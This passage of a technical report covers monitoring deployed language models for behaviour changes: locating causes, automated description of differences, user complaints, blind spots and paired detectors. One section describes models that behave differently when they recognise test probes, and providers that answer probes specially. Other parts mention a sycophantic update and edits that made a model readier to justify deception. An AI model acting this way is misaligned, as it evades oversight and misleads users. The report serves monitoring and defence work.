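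Whether a change matters depends on what the system is for. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) counts a change as a behavioural shift only if it exceeds a threshold chosen for the application. In its example, three successive versions of a model correctly recommend an urgent call for medical help 85%, 90% and 20% of the time. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the second change is a shift, but logprob tracking would probably raise an alarm at both.

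A repair also shows up as a sudden change. Someone who began monitoring Claude in the middle of the 2025 routing fault would have taken the faulty answers as normal and the repair as the change. The shape of the series also doesn't show whether a change was intended, since a programming mistake and a deliberate cost saving can produce the same step.

### Finding the cause

It makes sense to start with the checks that the observer controls and leave those that depend on the provider until last.

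Repeating the test on fresh probes is more informative if the observer also resends the original ones. If both sets have shifted, the change is probably broad. If only the original probes have shifted, it may be confined to a few topics. If neither set shows a shift, either the change has ended or the alarm was noise, though noise is unlikely if the original shift was very large.

Comparing other hosts of the same model then helps show whether the change is in the model, the host or the relay service. For a closed model, the other hosts are cloud platforms and the company's own products. The observer can also vary the settings they control. For example, if the shift disappears when every request specifies the reasoning effort, the provider has probably changed the default.

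The next step is to look for the prompts that account for the change. Suppose a monitor asks 200 questions and the average share of correct answers falls from 80% to 77%. Every question may have fallen by 3 points, or ten may have fallen by 60. With 20 answers to each question before the break and 20 after it, the standard error of the change in a single question is about 13 points. A fall of 3 points is too small to detect in any one question, while a fall of 60 is nearly five standard errors. Noise alone would move about one question in 200 by 35 points or more, so the observer should use half of the answers to pick out suspicious questions and the other half to confirm them.

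**Changelogs and status pages** may mention the change, but early notices can be vague. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation into "a potential issue" affecting three parts of its API. Eight minutes later, the page gave no cause, and "degraded performance" could mean slow replies or errors as well as worse answers. A notice may also match the date of the break by coincidence. If a provider posts a notice every two weeks on average, and the observer can only place the break within a five-day period, the chance that an unrelated notice falls in that period is about 30%.

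Finally, the observer can **ask the provider**, preferably giving the dates, the prompts and examples of old and new answers. In the monitoring campaigns described earlier, only Parasail confirmed a change. A provider may also sincerely deny a change that did happen. When users complained about Claude Code in March 2026, Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problems in its own use of the product or in its evaluations.

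### Describing the change in plain language

Knowing which prompts now get different answers doesn't show how the answers differ. A person can read a few dozen old and new answers and form a theory, but people easily find patterns in noise. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to propose differences and another to test them on answers that weren't shown to the first.

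The method compares an original model with an altered one. Both models answer the same prompts, which are grouped by topic. For each group, GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each model and describes the difference in at most 100 words. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next, then receives this description and one answer to a prompt outside GPT-5's sample. It is not told which model wrote the answer, and it rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.

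After 80 to 400 such ratings, depending on the experiment, a rank test checks whether answers from the original model tend to score higher. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then determines which descriptions to retain, limiting the expected share of false ones among them to 5%. GPT-5 summarises the recurring themes in the retained descriptions.

Pope and colleagues first planted known differences by telling one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer like a particular kind of person, such as a narcissist or a supporter of gun rights. They tried 36 of these personas four times each, and looked for each one with prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one group of prompts produced a description that matched the planted persona, according to a judge model. On average, 65% of the groups did. For instance, when the persona was a believer in Hinduism, statements about same-sex attraction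 were enough to reveal it.

That success rate depends on a loose definition of a match. The judge agreed with two human raters on 83% and 77% of a sample of descriptions, and the humans agreed with each other on 77%. Some personas were much harder to find than others. The wish to influence the world appeared in 88% of the prompt groups, but opposition to LGBTQ rights appeared in only 10%, probably because the model was reluctant to express it.

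Pope and colleagues then examined three real alterations of small Llama models. The table shows how many descriptions passed the test, averaged over three runs.

| Alteration | Personality statements (135 groups) | Unfinished sentences (50 groups) | Questions about common misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts in the weights | 41 | 37 | 13 |
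| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited facts had surprisingly wide effects. One edit changed a man's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards the model often brought up politics in Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. It also became more willing to justify deception. A conventional test that measures agreement with the same personality statements barely detected these effects, with an average change of about 1.5 percentage points.

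The zero result for Harry Potter is some evidence that false alarms are rare, because GPT-5 could have described a spurious difference in any of 135 groups. Comparing a model with itself would be a cleaner check. The number of retained descriptions also depends on which model rates them. For the edited facts, Qwen3-Next accepted about 29 descriptions per set of prompts, while a Gemini model accepted 14.

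A description that passes is useful for telling the two models apart, but some of its clauses may be false. GPT-5 tends to combine several differences in one description, and one of them may account for most of its usefulness. The method also relies on typical answers, so it can miss rare failures. It costs about 9 cents per description, or $18 for all 200 groups, not counting the cost of the answers themselves. Pope and colleagues recommend it for investigating a change afterwards, not for continuous monitoring.

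To apply Pope and colleagues' method to a deployed system, an observer would treat stored answers from before the break as the original model's and recent ones as the altered model's. The method doesn't use peers, but the observer could easily add them by testing each retained description on the peers' old and new answers. If a description separates the peers' answers as well as it separates the system's own, it describes a shared change.

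### User complaints as evidence

User complaints are nearly independent evidence of a change. Users write their own prompts, use their own accounts and don't rely on the observer's judge or software, so a fault in the monitoring can't cause them to complain. They also use the finished product, which many monitors never test.

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025, to see whether posts could reveal unexpected effects of the product early. They sorted the posts by topic using a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that represents each post by a few recurring features, and used a language model to name the topics.

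The monitoring method PuLSE runs two kinds of betting test on each day's posts. One checks whether the current list of topics still describes the posts well, and a failure triggers a new list, which happened three times in three years. The other checks whether a chosen topic has grown by more than 5% from its earlier level. Both tests remain valid however often someone looks at the results.

Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The rise began around the launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. PuLSE would have raised an alert as early as 29 October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update.

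This result is less impressive than it sounds, partly because Dai and colleagues chose the therapy topic by hand, knowing what had happened. When the test instead used topics learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, it never raised an alert. They also point out that OpenAI had mentioned emotional reliance on GPT-4o in August 2024. Five and a half months is a long delay for detecting a sudden break, though the therapy posts grew gradually.

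A rise in posts is also only indirect evidence about the model. People post about what seems new or upsetting, and the forum's users are more often young, male and educated than the general population. Their expectations also change. Among posts asking for help, the share about ChatGPT not working as expected grew from 17% to 32% over the period. Like the Arena voters who became harder to please, users may complain more about a system that hasn't changed.

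Complaints also have a constant background rate. About 3% of all posts, or roughly four a day, mentioned a recent decline in quality. If posts were independent, a doubling of that rate would be about two standard deviations above normal after one day, which is hard to distinguish from chance, and about five after a week, which is clear. But posts aren't independent, because one popular complaint encourages others. An observer should therefore give more weight to complaints written before the story spread, and to specific ones, such as Thai words in an English answer. Counting complaints about rival products over the same days would provide a comparison with peers.

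The dispute over Claude Code in spring 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret complaints as they arise. Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that Claude had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*. The researcher Paul Calcraft replied that the benchmark results people were citing came from different sets of tests. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, attributed the recent changes mainly to product choices, such as showing less of the model's thinking.

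Users correctly noticed that something had gone wrong, but many misidentified the cause. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reports that some suspected Anthropic of weakening the model to save money. The company later blamed three changes to the software around the model. Each had affected different users at different times, and Anthropic wrote that together they "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". Contradictory complaints are therefore only weak evidence that there is no real fault. Anthropic's explanation doesn't fit the dates perfectly, since Laurenzo saw a decline from January and the first of the three changes came in March.

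### Changes that probes miss

**Gradual drift** can escape a detector that compares recent days with the days just before them. If the target loses 0.1 points a day relative to its peers, its average over the last ten days is 1 point below its average over the previous ten, however long the drift continues. With daily noise of 2 points, that difference is only 1.1 standard errors. After a year, the target has lost 36 points. A CUSUM that compares each day with a fixed usual level would, at the standard settings, raise an alarm after about 24 days, though it would report the drift as a step.

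**A change on a topic that no probe covers** may also go unnoticed. In the Harry Potter experiment, detection depended on the choice of prompts: 135 groups of personality statements revealed nothing, while the unfinished sentences revealed a mild loss of accuracy and detail. Logprob tracking and border inputs help when the weights change, but they may miss a filter that acts only on certain subjects, so an observer needs prompts about each subject of concern.

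**A change in the product but not the API** will be missed by the many monitors that probe only the API, as the Grok and Claude Code incidents showed. Probing a product is harder because it may remember earlier conversations, search the web or adapt to the account. The observer needs a clean account with these features in a fixed state, and even then will miss faults that appear only in long or interrupted sessions, which is where user complaints are most valuable.

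**A change that affects few requests or few accounts** can escape detection. A fault in a small share of every user's requests barely moves an average. If a provider tries a new version on a sample of accounts, an observer with one account will usually see no change. When 5% of accounts receive the new version, an observer with 20 accounts has a 64% chance that at least one is included, and needs 59 accounts for a 95% chance. The observer also has to analyse each account separately, because averaging them would hide the one that changed.

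### When a provider or a model recognises the probes

A provider could recognise an observer's probes and answer them differently from other requests. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method, which sends the letter "x" every hour, a pattern that is easy to recognise. They argue that special treatment could create inconsistencies that other tests could detect, and that being caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. These are reasons to expect such behaviour to be uncommon, but they don't rule it out.

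A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, without any action by its provider. If it always refuses dangerous requests that look like tests, the probes would show no change when an update makes it more willing to help ordinary users with the same requests. Conversely, an update that only makes a model better at recognising tests may suddenly improve its measured behaviour while its behaviour towards users stays the same.

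Varied, realistic probes reduce both risks. The observer can draw new questions every day from a large collection that resembles real use, and send them at irregular times. Changing the questions adds noise, because some days' questions are harder than others. If the questions' success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, a new draw of 200 adds about 2.1 points of noise to the daily average. Sending the same new questions to the target and its peers removes much of that noise from the difference series, since questions that are hard for one system tend to be hard for others.

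Keeping some fixed prompts is still useful. If they show no change while similar new ones do, the provider may be treating the fixed ones differently, although a narrow change in behaviour could produce the same pattern. Making the probes realistic doesn't remove the problem, because the observer can't confirm that they pass for ordinary requests. An invented programming task may lack the history and clutter of a real project, and a capable model might detect this.

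### Why a relative detector needs an absolute one

A relative detector ignores any change that the target and its peers share equally. That is useful when a judge becomes stricter, but a shared change may also be real and dangerous. If every system in a fleet went from recommending urgent medical help in 90% of emergencies to 20%, every difference series would stay flat. This could happen if all the hosts of a model adopted the same faulty version.

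An absolute detector compares the target's own scores with their earlier level or a fixed limit, such as a minimum of 85% correct advice in emergencies. Running it beside the relative detector gives four combinations of alarm and no alarm.

| Absolute detector | Relative detector | What this suggests | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No change that these probes can detect | Continue, with some new probes and an eye on user complaints |
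| Alarm | No alarm | A shared change, either in the measurement or in most of the systems | Regrade stored answers and look at a frozen local copy |
| No alarm | Alarm | A change in the peers, or a change in the target that an opposite shared change hides | See which pairs shifted, then regrade stored answers |
| Alarm | Alarm | A local break, or a new judge that treats the target's style differently | Regrade stored answers, then look for the cause |

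A detector can miss a real change. Suppose the target's own scores fall by 5 points with a standard error of 1.5, and its difference from the peers also falls by 5 points, with a standard error of 2.1. If both detectors require a change of three standard errors, only the absolute detector raises an alarm. The table would then suggest a shared change, even though the two estimates are identical and point to a local break. The observer should therefore compare the estimated sizes and their margins of error as well as the alarms.

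Two detectors can raise up to twice as many false alarms as one. If both are CUSUMs with k = 0.5, raising the threshold h from 5 to about 5.7 compensates for this. The higher threshold delays detection of a one-standard-deviation break by between one and two measurements.
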